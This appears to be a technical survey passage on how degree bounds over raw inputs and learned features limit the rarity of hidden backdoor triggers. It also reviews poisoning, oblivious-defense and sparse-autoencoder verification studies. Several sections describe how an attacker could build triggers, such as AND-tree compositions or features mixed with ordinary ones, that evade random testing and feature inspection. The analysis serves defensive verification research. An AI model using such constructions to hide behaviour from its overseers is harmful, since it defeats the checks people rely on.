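Training data never include every possible input, so many functions fit them equally well, and the structure of the network affects which one it learns. Zhang and colleagues study this effect in their model of hidden bits. They prove that when tasks of low degree over those bits are more common than others, the features that give the lowest total degree are the hidden bits, up to reordering and negation. The proof requires some tasks of degree 1, because without them the three-bit XOR recoding that preserves a cap at degree 2 would give an equally low total degree.

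That result counts degree over parity functions. Other functions might be easier for a network to build, so Zhang and colleagues consider counting degree in a different basis. They call a change of basis compatible if it leaves the degree of every parity function unchanged. Under a compatible change, the hidden bits remain the best features. They also prove that under some incompatible changes, some hidden bits have a high degree over the best features.

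The proof uses a basis that swaps single bits with larger parity functions, which we can illustrate with four hidden bits. Imagine a network that can multiply three features as cheaply as other networks copy one, but finds copying as costly as they find multiplying three. Its best features are the four products of three hidden bits. It can recover x1 by multiplying three of them, since

(x1x2x3)(x1x2x4)(x1x3x4) = x1.

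This function has degree 1 under the network's own measure, but its ordinary degree over the features is 3. So a preference for low degree can lead two networks to learn different features if their architectures make different functions easy to compute.

The theorem takes the basis as given and doesn't calculate one for any real architecture. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that architecture matters in practice. They trained four-layer networks to fit ordinary polynomials on inputs between -1 and 1, then tested them between -2 and 2. Standard networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing half of these with units that copy or square their input greatly reduced the errors on polynomials of degree 2 and 3. A similar change helped a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predict the motion of balls that were larger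 and faster than those in training. Both versions of the transformer fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the change affected how they generalised. However, these experiments involve real-valued functions and don't measure degree over bits.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects architecture to degree more directly. It studies models that are trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. In the version for bits, only the first few bits vary during training and the rest are always +1. The training data therefore contain no information about how the later bits affect the answer, so how the model handles them depends on its inductive bias.

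They describe these preferences with minimum-degree solutions. Among all functions that fit the training data, the minimum-degree solution has the least weight at the highest degree, then the least at the next degree down, and so on. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues showed that a random feature model reaches this solution over ordinary bits. Such a model is a network that trains only its output weights and leaves the others at random values. Chen and colleagues state that if the network first projects its input onto chosen directions, it instead reaches the minimum-degree solution over products of those projections.

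The paper's worked example contains an error. The target is 4x1 + 3x2, and x2 is always +1 in training. The paper gives 4x1 as the ordinary minimum-degree solution, but this doesn't fit the training data. The correct solution is 4x1 + 3, which matches the target in training but fails when x2 is -1. The paper then rotates the input to u = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 and v = 0.6x1 - 0.8x2, and claims that the minimum-degree solution becomes 5u, which is the target. But 3 + 3.2u + 2.4v, which is 4x1 + 3 in the new coordinates, also fits the training data. Its squared degree-1 coefficients sum to 16, compared with 25 for 5u, so the paper's definition ranks it ahead of 5u.

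The rotation couldn't have helped, because the network's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so it behaves the same way after any rotation of its input. Discarding v does help, because 5u is the only function of the form a + bu that fits the training data. The example therefore supports their broader point that an architecture can supply what the data leave out, but it does so by removing other functions that fit the data.

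Chen and colleagues also analyse a simplified form of attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. In their version, the weights depend only on position. If each pair of positions has its own weight, training leaves the weights for unseen positions at zero, and the model fails on longer inputs. If the weights depend only on the distance between positions, the model generalises exactly when every distance the target uses also occurs within the training length.

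They describe both results as minimum-degree solutions over sets of functions that depend on the architecture. This is correct, but the reference to degree adds little. In both cases the training data determine every coefficient that affects the training outputs, and the solution sets the others to zero. Any rule that minimises the size of the coefficients would select the same function, even without considering degree. The attention results therefore show how sharing weights between positions affects generalisation, but they are not separate evidence that transformers are biased towards low-degree functions.

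## What does a degree bound over raw inputs guarantee?

A bound on degree over raw bits limits how rare a model's unusual behaviour can be. A function of degree d is either zero on every input or nonzero on at least a fraction 2^-d of them.

### The smallest possible difference

To prove this, suppose f is not identically zero, and let S be a largest set of bits with a nonzero coefficient, so that S contains d bits. Fix the bits outside S in any way. Each term of f becomes a constant times a product of some of the bits in S. Only sets that contain S can contribute to the product of all d bits, and no set larger than S has a nonzero coefficient, so the coefficient of S does not change. The restricted function is therefore not identically zero, and it must be nonzero on at least one setting of the bits in S. This is true for each of the 2^(n-d) ways to fix the other bits, so f is nonzero on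 at least 2^(n-d) of the 2^n inputs.

The function that checks whether d particular bits are all +1 meets this bound exactly. Many functions exceed it, because the proof works for any set S that has a nonzero coefficient and isn't contained in a larger set that has one. The function x1 + x2x3x4 has degree 3, but we can take S to be x1 alone, which gives a fraction of at least 1/2.

If two models both have degree at most d, so does their difference. They therefore agree on every input or differ on at least a fraction 2^-d of inputs. For example, the majority of three bits and the function that copies x1 differ when x2 and x3 both disagree with x1. That happens on two of the eight inputs, which is above the degree-3 minimum of one in eight.

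To find a trigger this way, a verifier needs something to compare the model with, such as a trusted model of degree at most d. A rule that some output must never occur also works if the function that equals 1 when the output occurs and 0 otherwise has degree at most d.

The lemma also limits how many bits a yes-or-no model can use. Suppose a model has degree d and outputs +1 or -1. The difference between its outputs at xi = +1 and xi = -1 is a function of the other bits with degree at most d - 1. If the model uses xi, this difference is not always zero, so by the lemma, flipping xi changes the output on at least a fraction 2^-(d-1) of inputs. The average number of bits per input that would change the output if flipped individually equals the sum of each term's size times its weight. This is at most d, because no term has more than d bits and the weights add up to 1. Each bit the model uses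 adds at least 2^-(d-1) to this average, so the model can use at most d × 2^(d-1) bits, however long the input is. The limit is 12 bits at degree 3 and 5,120 at degree 10. A model with real-valued outputs has no such limit, since the sum of any number of bits has degree 1.

### The number of tests

If a random test exposes a difference with probability at least 2^-d, then N independent tests all miss it with probability at most (1 - 2^-d)^N. About 4.6 × 2^d tests are enough for a 99% chance of finding it, where 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100.

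| Degree | Tests for a 99% chance | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35 | less than a second |
| 10 | about 4,700 | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 4.8 million | 80 minutes |
| 30 | 4.9 billion | 57 days |
| 40 | 5 × 10^12 | 160 years |

Each extra degree doubles the number of tests. The number grows much more slowly with the desired confidence, since raising the chance of detection from 99% to 99.99% also only doubles it.

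The number of random tests needed doesn't depend on the length of the input. A verifier who wants certainty can instead test every input with at most d bits equal to -1, because a degree-d function's values on these inputs determine it everywhere. If we recode each bit as 1 when it is -1 and 0 when it is +1, we can work out the coefficients one at a time, starting with the smallest sets. For degree 3 on 100 bits, this takes 166,751 tests, which is practical. For degree 10 on 1,000 bits, it takes about 2.7 × 10^23 tests, whereas 4,700 random tests leave a 1% chance of missing a difference.

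### Tokens

The same argument works for tokens, with interaction order in place of degree. Suppose each position holds one of V tokens, all equally likely, and f has interaction order k. Let S be a set of k positions whose Efron-Stein term is not zero, and fix the tokens outside S. Every other term now depends on fewer than k of the positions in S. Such terms can't cancel the term for S, because that term averages to zero over each of its positions. So f is nonzero on at least one of the V^k choices of tokens for S. This holds for every choice of tokens outside S, so f is nonzero on at least a fraction V^-k of all texts.

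This guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because V is large. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a cap at order 3 still allows a trigger that fires only when three chosen positions hold three chosen tokens, which happens in a fraction 2^-48 of random texts. Finding this trigger with 99% probability by testing random texts takes about 1.3 × 10^15 tests, or 41,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. The same search takes about 20 billion tests at order 2 and about 300,000 at order 1.

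An attacker would probably prefer a phrase that works anywhere in the text. The number of times a three-token phrase appears is a sum of functions that each read three positions, so it also has interaction order 3. A random text of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where the phrase could start, so the chance that it appears rises to about 3.5 × 10^-12, which is still far too low for random testing to find it.

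Splitting the text into smaller units doesn't help much. With 256 possible bytes, order 3 gives a fraction of 2^-24, which 77 million tests can cover, but three bytes encode only three letters of ordinary English. A six-letter trigger word needs order 6 over bytes, which brings the fraction back to 2^-48.

A cap on degree over the bits of the token numbers can keep the amount of testing small, but only by excluding too many functions. With a cap of 10, no yes-or-no output can depend on whether a position holds one particular token, because that check has degree 16. A cap on interaction order lets a model recognise single tokens, but even a cap of 3 allows triggers that random testing can't find.

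### Limits of the guarantee

The lemma requires an exact bound on degree, and spectral concentration is not a substitute. For example, a model with a 40-bit trigger that outputs -1 when the trigger fires and +1 otherwise has degree 40. Its constant coefficient is 1 - 2 × 2^-40, so all but about 4 × 2^-40 of its Fourier weight (four parts in a trillion) is on the constant term.

More generally, suppose a model of degree d has outputs +1 and -1, and its output is reversed on a fraction δ of inputs. The change has total weight 4δ, so the new model has at most that much weight above degree d. An attacker can therefore reverse the output on any 1/400 of the inputs and leave at least 99% of the weight at degree d or below. Measurements of trained language models concern this kind of concentration at low degrees, so they can't establish the bound that the lemma needs.

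Random testing can't establish an exact bound either. A constant model and a model with a 40-bit trigger have about a 99.9% chance of giving identical results in a billion random tests. The bound has to come from how the model is built.

The lemma also gives no information about the size of a difference. If both models output only +1 or -1, every difference has size 2, but a real-valued difference can be too small to notice. For example, the fourth power of the average of 10,000 bits has degree 4 and is nonzero on nearly every input. It is below 0.0001 on all but a fraction of about 1.5 × 10^-23 of inputs, yet it equals 1 when all the bits are +1. A tester who ignores differences below 0.0001 would almost certainly never find that input. Applying a threshold to a low-degree score removes the guarantee, which is why a perceptron of order 1 can detect a 30-bit trigger.

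Finally, the inputs must be uniform. For a language model, this means random strings of tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A verifier can generate such strings, and if any text can produce a forbidden output, at least a fraction V^-k of these strings must produce it. So for rules that forbid an output, the lemma holds whatever text the model later receives. It is less useful for comparing two models, which may differ on gibberish in ways that don't matter.

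Tests on ordinary text have no such guarantee, because some patterns in the text are extremely rare. If two bits differ on only one in a billion inputs, then (x1 - x2)/2 has degree 1 but is nonzero only on those inputs. Learned features have the same problem because they are seldom uniform or independent.

### Removing triggers without finding them

The lemma restricts the model, whereas Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, restrict the correct labels and allow almost any model.

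In this setting, a buyer receives a model from a supplier who may have hidden a trigger in it. The supplier chooses the model but does not control the correct labels. The buyer can use random labelled examples to check that the model is accurate on nearly all inputs, but in general has to assume that the labels are close to a heavy function h, meaning one whose nonzero coefficients all have size at least τ. The buyer does not need to assume anything about the model's degree, coefficients or internal workings.

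The buyer then builds a clean replacement in three steps:

1. Query the supplier's model to list the sets of bits on which it has large coefficients.
2. Discard the model, and estimate the coefficient of each listed set from new labelled examples.
3. Add up the listed terms with their new coefficients, and take the sign of the total if the answer should be yes or no.

The first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which avoids checking all 2^n sets. It divides the sets into those that contain x1 and those that don't, then divides each group by x2, and so on. At each stage it estimates each group's total weight by querying the model at pairs of random inputs that agree on the bits it hasn't yet split on, then averaging the products of the outputs and the relevant parities. It drops any group with too little weight to contain a large coefficient. The total weight is at most 1, so at most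 about 4/τ² groups survive each stage, or 400 when τ = 0.1.

The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model the supplier might send, apart from a negligible chance that the algorithm fails. If the model and h each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the labels, their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. In the model, every coefficient that is nonzero in h therefore has size at least 2τ/3, and every coefficient that is zero in h has size at most τ/3. A cut-off at τ/2 recovers exactly the terms of h. The supplier can influence the replacement only through this list, so unless the algorithm fails, choosing a different sufficiently accurate model doesn't affect the replacement.

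Suppose the correct label is the parity of 100 bits, and the supplier's model gives that label unless the first 30 bits match a secret pattern, in which case it gives the opposite one. In this model, the full parity has a coefficient just below 1. The trigger adds about a billion other terms, each with a coefficient of about 2 × 10^-9. The list includes only the full parity, so the replacement is correct on every input, including those that match the pattern, and the buyer never learns that the pattern existed.

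This example has the highest possible degree, but it is the easiest case for the defence because it has a coefficient of size 1, the largest possible for a function with outputs +1 and -1. The defence therefore depends on the size of the coefficients, and the degree matters only through its effect on that size. A result similar to the 2^-d lemma holds for heavy functions. If two heavy functions with outputs +1 and -1 have different sets of terms, then some coefficient differs by at least τ, so the functions disagree on at least a fraction τ²/4 of inputs, whatever their degrees.

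The accuracy condition is strict. For yes-or-no labels, Goldwasser and colleagues require the model and h each to be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs, which is one in 14,400 for τ = 0.1 and one in 144 even for a parity function, where τ = 1. Their paper opens with a tax authority buying a fraud detector that is 90% accurate, well short of this condition for every heavy function.

A better proof might relax these constants, but not by much. Suppose the labels have two terms with coefficients of size τ, and the supplier deletes one from the model. The mean squared error is then τ², and the buyer can't recover the missing term by querying the model, so the supplier could control the replacement by choosing which term to delete.

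### Labels of logarithmic degree

Low degree does imply heavy coefficients if the outputs are +1 and -1. Every coefficient of a degree-d function is then a multiple of 2^(1-d). For a term of degree d, this follows from the proof of the lemma. After we fix the other bits, the term's coefficient is a sum of 2^d values of +1 or -1, divided by 2^d, and such a sum is even. So if the degree is at most log n (base 2), every nonzero coefficient has size at least 2/n.

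Goldwasser and colleagues use this case to show that cleaning a model can take less computation than training a new one. Otherwise, a buyer with labelled data could train their own model instead of using the supplier's. The standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes time that grows like n^(log n), which is about 10^30 for 1,024 bits. Computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists, even for functions that depend on only log n bits. The defence takes polynomial time because the buyer can find the terms by querying the supplier's model.

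With 1,024 bits, the degree is at most 10, and the model may be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. If the model itself had degree at most 10, this accuracy would prove it clean, because two different functions of degree at most 10 differ on at least 1/1,024 of inputs, so the model would have to equal h everywhere. The defence is useful because only the labels need to have low degree, so it works for a supplier's model of any degree.

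The guarantee still depends on uniform inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues apply a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which shows that if the inputs can have any distribution, querying labels doesn't make learning substantially easier. A learner can take a large random sample, treat it as the complete set of inputs, and answer its own queries from it. So no defence of this kind can work for every distribution while needing substantially fewer resources than retraining. This argument fails for uniform inputs because a sample covers only a tiny part of them, and queries can then make learning much easier. For example, cryptographers believe that learning an unknown parity function from noisy random examples is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the function quickly with queries.

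### Polynomials over real numbers

Another version of the defence does rely on degree. The inputs are points spread uniformly over a convex region of n-dimensional space, and the labels are close to a polynomial of degree at most d. The buyer corrects the model's answer at one point x*, which the attacker may have chosen, instead of replacing the whole model.

The buyer draws a random line through x* and queries the model at d + 1 points on it. Along a line, the polynomial has only one variable, so d + 1 values determine it, and the buyer can calculate its value at x*. The buyer repeats this on many lines and takes the median to remove the effect of the occasional bad answer.

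The method samples the points so that each one, taken alone, is uniform over the region. The model is accurate at nearly all such points, so a few corrupted regions can't affect many of the lines. An older defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model at points close to x* instead, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting everything near x*, which barely lowers the model's overall accuracy.

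The number of queries grows in proportion to d and doesn't depend on n, and the buyer needs no labelled examples to make the correction. But small errors in the model's answers become large ones at x*, because the buyer has to extrapolate a long way from points that are close together. In a space of many dimensions, almost all the volume is far from any given point. With 100 dimensions, half of the sampled points lie in the last 0.7% of the distance from x* to the edge of the region.

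In the proof, the error grows by a factor of 4 × (80nd²)^d. For n = 100 and d = 2, this is about 4 billion. To guarantee an answer within 0.01, the model must be accurate to about 2 × 10^-12 on at least 39 of every 40 inputs. At degree 3, the factor is about 1.5 × 10^15, and the required accuracy is finer than double-precision arithmetic can represent for numbers near 1.

A defender who wants the true value at x* cannot avoid some growth of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of (1 - r²)^(d/2) on the unit ball, where r is the distance from the centre and d is even. This polynomial equals 1 at the centre, but with 10,000 dimensions and d = 4 it exceeds 0.0001 on less than 2 × 10^-22 of the ball. If the supplier's model outputs 0 everywhere, the defender cannot tell from any set of queries whether the correct answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

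Whether either version applies to practical AI systems depends on the labels. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to realistic tasks are close to a heavy function of uniform bits or to a low-degree polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues say that finding broader families that are common in real data is an open problem. They also suggest using the model's code and parameters, which their methods ignore.

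### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

A defender with access to the parameters might try to work out the trigger condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies when this is possible for triggers that an attacker installs by adding examples with chosen labels to the training data (poisoning).

The main proof uses the attacker's training procedure as a method for learning the trigger condition. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the condition, a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recognise triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. So an attacker can't use poisoning to install a condition that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough examples can reconstruct any condition the attacker can install.

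Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger conditions of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single position, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. With a random key that made the condition as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result depends on whether the condition is learnable, which is a different property from its degree. With noise-free random examples, a defender can find which bits a parity function uses by solving linear equations, even if it uses thousands. Functions of only log n bits have much lower degree, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for learning them from random examples.

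The proof doesn't cover triggers an attacker writes directly into the model's weights. It also assumes the defender already has examples that set off the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make them hard to find. If a 30-bit trigger fires on one random input in a billion, a defender needs billions of random tests to collect the first few examples.

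## Does the guarantee hold when degree is counted over learned features?

For uniformly random bits, a function of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^-d of inputs. Learned features are rarely uniform or independent, and without those properties, degree alone doesn't guarantee this minimum.

### A trigger as a feature

Suppose the early layers of a model check whether 40 particular bits match a secret pattern. They set a feature z to 1 if the bits match and 0 otherwise, and the head copies z to the output. An output of 1 breaks a safety rule, so the model breaks the rule on 2^-40 of all inputs, or about one in a trillion. The head has degree 1 over the features, but the lemma for uniform bits does not apply to them. If it did, the model would break the rule on at least half of all inputs, and seven random tests would have a 99% chance of exposing it.

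An attacker can also add the trigger to a useful model without raising its degree. If an honest head has degree 3 over the other features, that head plus z still has degree 3.

The lemma's proof still shows that the head is nonzero on at least one setting of the features in its largest term, but the proof also assumes that all those settings are equally likely. In the example, one of z's two settings is much rarer than the other, and the head is nonzero only on the rare one.

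### Features with a minimum probability

To repair the proof, we assume that every feature is binary and takes each of its two values with probability at least b > 0, whatever the values of the other features. Then a head of degree d that isn't the zero polynomial is nonzero with probability at least b^d. For independent uniform bits, b is 1/2.

In *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights*, Klivans and Meka (2017) prove a lemma of this kind for random bits and use it to learn probability distributions from samples. The application to learned features and the calculations based on it below are new and do not come from their paper.

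The proof removes one feature at a time. We choose a feature z from a highest-degree term of the head and write the head as zA + B, where A and B don't contain z. Whenever A is nonzero, the head differs between the two values of z, so at least one value of z makes it nonzero. Whatever the other features are, z takes that value with probability at least b. The head is therefore nonzero with probability at least b times the probability that A is nonzero. A has degree d - 1, so we can repeat the argument on A. After d steps only a nonzero constant is left, so the head is nonzero with probability at least b^d.

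The bound is exact in some cases. If d independent features each equal 1 with probability b, their product is nonzero with probability b^d.

With b = 1/10,000 and d = 2, the minimum is 10^-8, or one input in 100 million. Finding behaviour that rare with 99% probability takes about 460 million tests, or just over five days at 1,000 tests a second. At degree 3 the minimum is 10^-12, which is about as rare as the 40-bit trigger.

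| Minimum probability b | Tests at degree 1 | Tests at degree 2 | Tests at degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7 | 17 | 35 |
| 1/10 | 44 | 459 | 4,600 |
| 1/100 | 459 | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| 1/10,000 | 46,000 | 460 million | 4.6 × 10^12 |

Each extra degree multiplies the number of tests the verifier needs by 1/b. With b = 1/10,000, one more degree over features increases that number about as much as 13 more degrees over uniform bits.

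Unlike the simpler lemma, Klivans and Meka's lemma also limits how small the nonzero value can be. If the bits are written as +1 and -1, the function is at least as large as the coefficient of the chosen term with probability at least b^d. This bound is useful only if the coefficient is large. For the fourth power of the average of 10,000 bits, the degree-4 coefficients are only 2.4 × 10^-15.

One advantage of this version over the uniform lemma is that the tests can use ordinary text. If b is positive for ordinary text, every combination of feature values occurs there with positive probability. Suppose a function of degree d over the features is nonzero exactly when the model breaks a rule. If even one text can make the model break the rule, at least a fraction b^d of ordinary texts do too.

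### Why sparse features make b small

Researchers often extract features from a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training penalises active features, so each feature is off for almost every input, and b can't be higher than the small probability that any given feature is on.

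In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest has about a million features and the largest about 34 million, but on average fewer than 300 are on for any token. The average feature is therefore on for less than one token in 3,500 in the smallest dictionary and one in 110,000 in the largest. If we treat each feature as either on or off, the guarantee for a head of degree 2 over the largest dictionary is at most 8 × 10^-11.

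Larger dictionaries also tend to split a feature into narrower ones. *Many Are My Names* (2026) assumes, based on earlier measurements, that an autoencoder splits one underlying feature into about 2.5 parts, each active on a correspondingly smaller share of the samples. Such a split lowers b by a factor of 2.5 and the guarantee at degree 2 by a factor of about 6, even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

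A verifier could try to raise b by leaving out rare features, but would lose some interpretable ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that one of its most interpretable features, for a raised half of the diaphragm, was on at only 159 of 500,000 positions. It found no correlation across the dictionary between how often a feature is on and how interpretable it is.

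Not every feature is this rare. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that are on for more than 10% of tokens. The proof removes features one at a time, so it can use a separate minimum probability for each. If a largest term contains two features, with minimums of 1/10 and 1/10,000, the head is nonzero with probability at least 10^-5. Using the smaller minimum for both would give only 10^-8. As with uniform bits, the bound can be computed from any term that isn't contained in a larger one, so a verifier can choose the term that gives the highest bound.

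### Features that can't vary independently

A feature can be on half of the time and still have a tiny b, because the condition must hold for all values of the other features. Klivans and Meka give a lower bound on b for the Ising model, a family of distributions in which pairs of bits tend to agree or disagree. If the influences on any one bit have a total strength of at most λ, then b is at least e^(-2λ)/2. This bound is about 0.07 for λ = 1 but only about 1 in 44,000 for λ = 5, even if every bit is on half of the time.

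When the other features determine a feature, b is zero. This happens in autoencoders that turn on a fixed number of features. The autoencoder in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) has 4,096 features and keeps 32 of them on for each token. If we know which of the first 4,095 are on, we know whether the last one is.

The degree is then ambiguous as well. If exactly 32 features are on, their values add up to 32. The expression z1(z2 + z3 + ... + z4096) has degree 2, but it always equals 31z1, which has degree 1. Multiplying any 32 features also detects the pattern in which those features are on, because no others can be on at the same time. Every function of the on/off pattern therefore has a polynomial of degree at most 32, so capping the degree at 32 excludes none of these functions.

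We could remove the ambiguity by always using the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the feature combinations seen in testing, but this can miss what happens on other combinations. Suppose that in every test text, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is on only when a more general feature for bridges is also on. A head that multiplies the first feature by one minus the second outputs zero on every test text, so the lowest-degree fit is the constant 0. An attacker who finds an unusual text that turns on the first feature without the second will get a nonzero output. Such hierarchies are common enough in discussions of learned features that *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to be realistic, includes them in its artificial data.

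The guarantee can still hold when a large dictionary contains a few rigid relationships. *Learning the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model Even at Low Temperature* (2024) loosens Klivans and Meka's condition for a learning problem. It requires the condition to hold only approximately, and only on a set of inputs whose probability doesn't shrink as the number of variables grows.

A similar relaxation works for verification. Choose a largest term of the head. Suppose that on a fraction p of inputs, once the features outside the term are fixed, each feature inside it takes each value with probability at least b, regardless of the others inside it. No values of the outside features can cancel the term, so the head is nonzero with probability at least p × b^d. If p is 1/2, the verifier needs twice as many tests as when p is 1. The relaxation doesn't help when the features inside the term constrain each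 other, as the two bridge features do.

### Bounding every layer

A designer could respond to the trigger feature by capping each layer's degree over the previous layer, so that no single layer can check 40 bits. But the layers' degrees can multiply, so ten layers of degree 2 can reach a degree of 2^10 = 1,024 over the inputs.

A tree of pairwise ANDs attains this maximum. The first layer computes the AND of each pair of 1,024 input bits, grouped into 512 separate pairs. With bits written as 0 or 1, each AND is the product of two bits. The second layer combines those 512 results in pairs, and the tenth layer produces a single output, which is 1 only if all 1,024 bits are 1.

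| Layer | Degree over the bits | Fraction of inputs on which a feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| 6 | 64 | 5 × 10^-20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 × 10^-309 |

A tree of six degree-2 layers is enough for a 40-bit trigger. The features in each layer depend on separate bits, so they are independent and the b^d bound is exact at every step. Each layer therefore squares the value of b it receives. A verifier who looks at one layer at a time sees only simple functions, while b becomes too small for any test to find the output.

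If we replace each AND with a product of bits written as +1 and -1, each layer's degree stays the same, but the network now outputs the parity of all the bits. A cap on each layer's degree can't distinguish the two networks, even though a few tests would reveal the parity network's behaviour and almost never reveal the AND network's.

This growth also occurs with functions other than ANDs and parities. According to *Separations between Combinatorial Measures for Transitive Functions* (2021), when one yes-or-no function takes as its inputs the outputs of copies of another, and each copy reads its own block of bits, the degrees of the two functions multiply, up to a constant factor. A designer who relies on the composition bound can use at most four layers of degree 2 if the total degree must stay at or below 20.

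Allowing some error in the polynomials doesn't solve the problem either. The approximate degree of a function is the lowest degree of a polynomial that stays within a fixed error, such as 1/3, of the function on every input. *A General Composition Theorem for Approximate Degree* (Pednekar and Podder, 2026) proves that approximate degrees also multiply, up to a constant factor, when one yes-or-no function is applied to the outputs of copies of another, each on a separate block of inputs, provided both functions are defined on all inputs.

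The constant factor matters when there are many layers. The polynomial (x + y)/3 is within 1/3 of the AND of x and y on all four inputs, so each gate in the tree has approximate degree 1. The product of these degrees over ten layers is also 1, yet no polynomial of degree 1 comes within 1/3 of the AND of 1,024 bits. Capping every layer at approximate degree 1 would therefore still allow the whole tree.

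Networks can build up degree through training as well as by design. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, study networks whose units square their inputs, so that layer ℓ computes polynomials of degree 2^ℓ. They prove that for certain families of target functions, a variant of gradient descent, the standard training method, learns the target one quadratic function at a time. Their illustration is

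x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + 0.1(x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ + x3²)²,

which has degree 8. The network should first learn the sum x1⁴ + 2x2⁴ and then use it as a feature, so that the remaining part is only a quadratic function of that feature and x3².

The theorem doesn't show that training would produce a rare trigger, because it assumes real-valued inputs and requires each deeper layer to contribute much less than the one before. In practice, it also applies only to very shallow networks, because the width of the target's layer ℓ is roughly the 2^ℓ-th root of the number of inputs. A tenth layer with two units would need about 2^1,024 inputs.

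In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, lower layers trained alone learn features that partly fit patterns belonging to higher layers. Training the higher layers then corrects these features. A verifier who checks a feature before training ends may therefore have to check it again afterwards.

### Checking each feature instead

Even without a guarantee about rarity, a low degree over features can make a model easier to inspect. An inspector can check each feature and a simple head instead of working out what the whole model does on every input. A head of degree 2 over 1,000 features has at most 500,501 coefficients, so a computer can check them all and list every feature or pair of features that could contribute to a forbidden output. The million-feature dictionary has about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs, still far fewer than the number of possible texts.

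For the model that copies a 40-bit trigger, the list contains only z. The verifier can look directly for what turns z on instead of searching for the trigger at random. It might not even need to find out. If z is never on in the tests, the verifier can fix it at 0, which removes the trigger without changing any test result.

This defence works only if the trigger has a feature to itself, and an attacker can avoid that. Suppose feature z is 1 if the text is in French or contains the trigger, and feature w is 1 if the text is in French. Both are often 1 and both are useful, so removing either would damage the model. But z(1 - w) has degree 2 and is 1 only when the trigger appears in a text that isn't in French. When w is 0, z is almost always 0 too, so b is tiny although neither feature is rare.

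The check therefore has to establish exactly which inputs turn each feature on, including any exceptions to its usual meaning, so that a verifier can tell what the terms of the head mean. It also has to establish how often each feature is on, both overall and for each combination of the other features, so that the verifier can tell how many tests would reveal those terms.

Existing checks of features are much weaker than this. Templeton and colleagues tested whether four features match their descriptions by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly 1,000 activations of each. The strongest activations matched well. But even if all 1,000 had matched, exceptions making up one in 220 activations would have had about a 1% chance of being absent from the sample, and a trigger could be billions of times rarer than those exceptions.

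A verifier also can't safely ignore weak activations, because a head that multiplies features can amplify them. Templeton and colleagues report that their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so its name is falsely reassuring.

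It is hard to measure how often the features that matter most are on. Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it was never on in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in their largest dictionary, or 22 million, were dead. A feature that is on for a fraction 2^-40 of tokens has less than one chance in 100,000 of appearing in such a sample, so it would almost certainly look dead too. An autoencoder might also learn no feature for the trigger, because the trigger doesn't occur in its training data. The three dictionaries account for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, and a check of the features doesn't cover the rest.

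If the features are unrestricted, the check is as hard as the original problem, because one of the features can be the whole model. Proving that this feature is never on then means proving that the model never gives the forbidden output, so the cryptographic limit on detecting triggers in arbitrary circuits also applies.

Repeating the check at each earlier layer doesn't avoid this. Each feature is the output of a head that reads the layer below, so the verifier can list the combinations of lower-layer features that turn it on, then do the same for each of those features. In the AND tree, the verifier can easily trace back to the input and recover the trigger, because only one combination turns on each feature. In general, though, the number of combinations can multiply at every layer. The verifier also has to determine whether the features in a combination can all be on together, which depends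 on everything below them.

The check is practical when the features are simple functions of the raw inputs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, that represent individual tokens regardless of context. If a model's structure guarantees that a feature depends on only one token, a verifier can try every token in a 65,536-token vocabulary and know exactly when the feature is on. A feature that depends on two tokens has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which are still feasible to check, but one that depends on three has 2.8 × 10^14.

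Features can also read many bits and still have low degree. If each feature has degree at most 5 over uniform bits and the head has degree 2, the whole model has degree at most 10 by the composition bound. If the model marks a forbidden output with a nonzero value, that output then occurs on at least 1 in 1,024 inputs, no matter how the features depend on each other. The verifier no longer needs to know b, but needs proof that every feature has degree at most 5 over the raw inputs.

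## What features do trained networks learn, and how do they lower the degree?

Researchers know what some of the features represent in a few trained networks. For these networks, we can compare a task's degree over its raw inputs with its degree over the learned features.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

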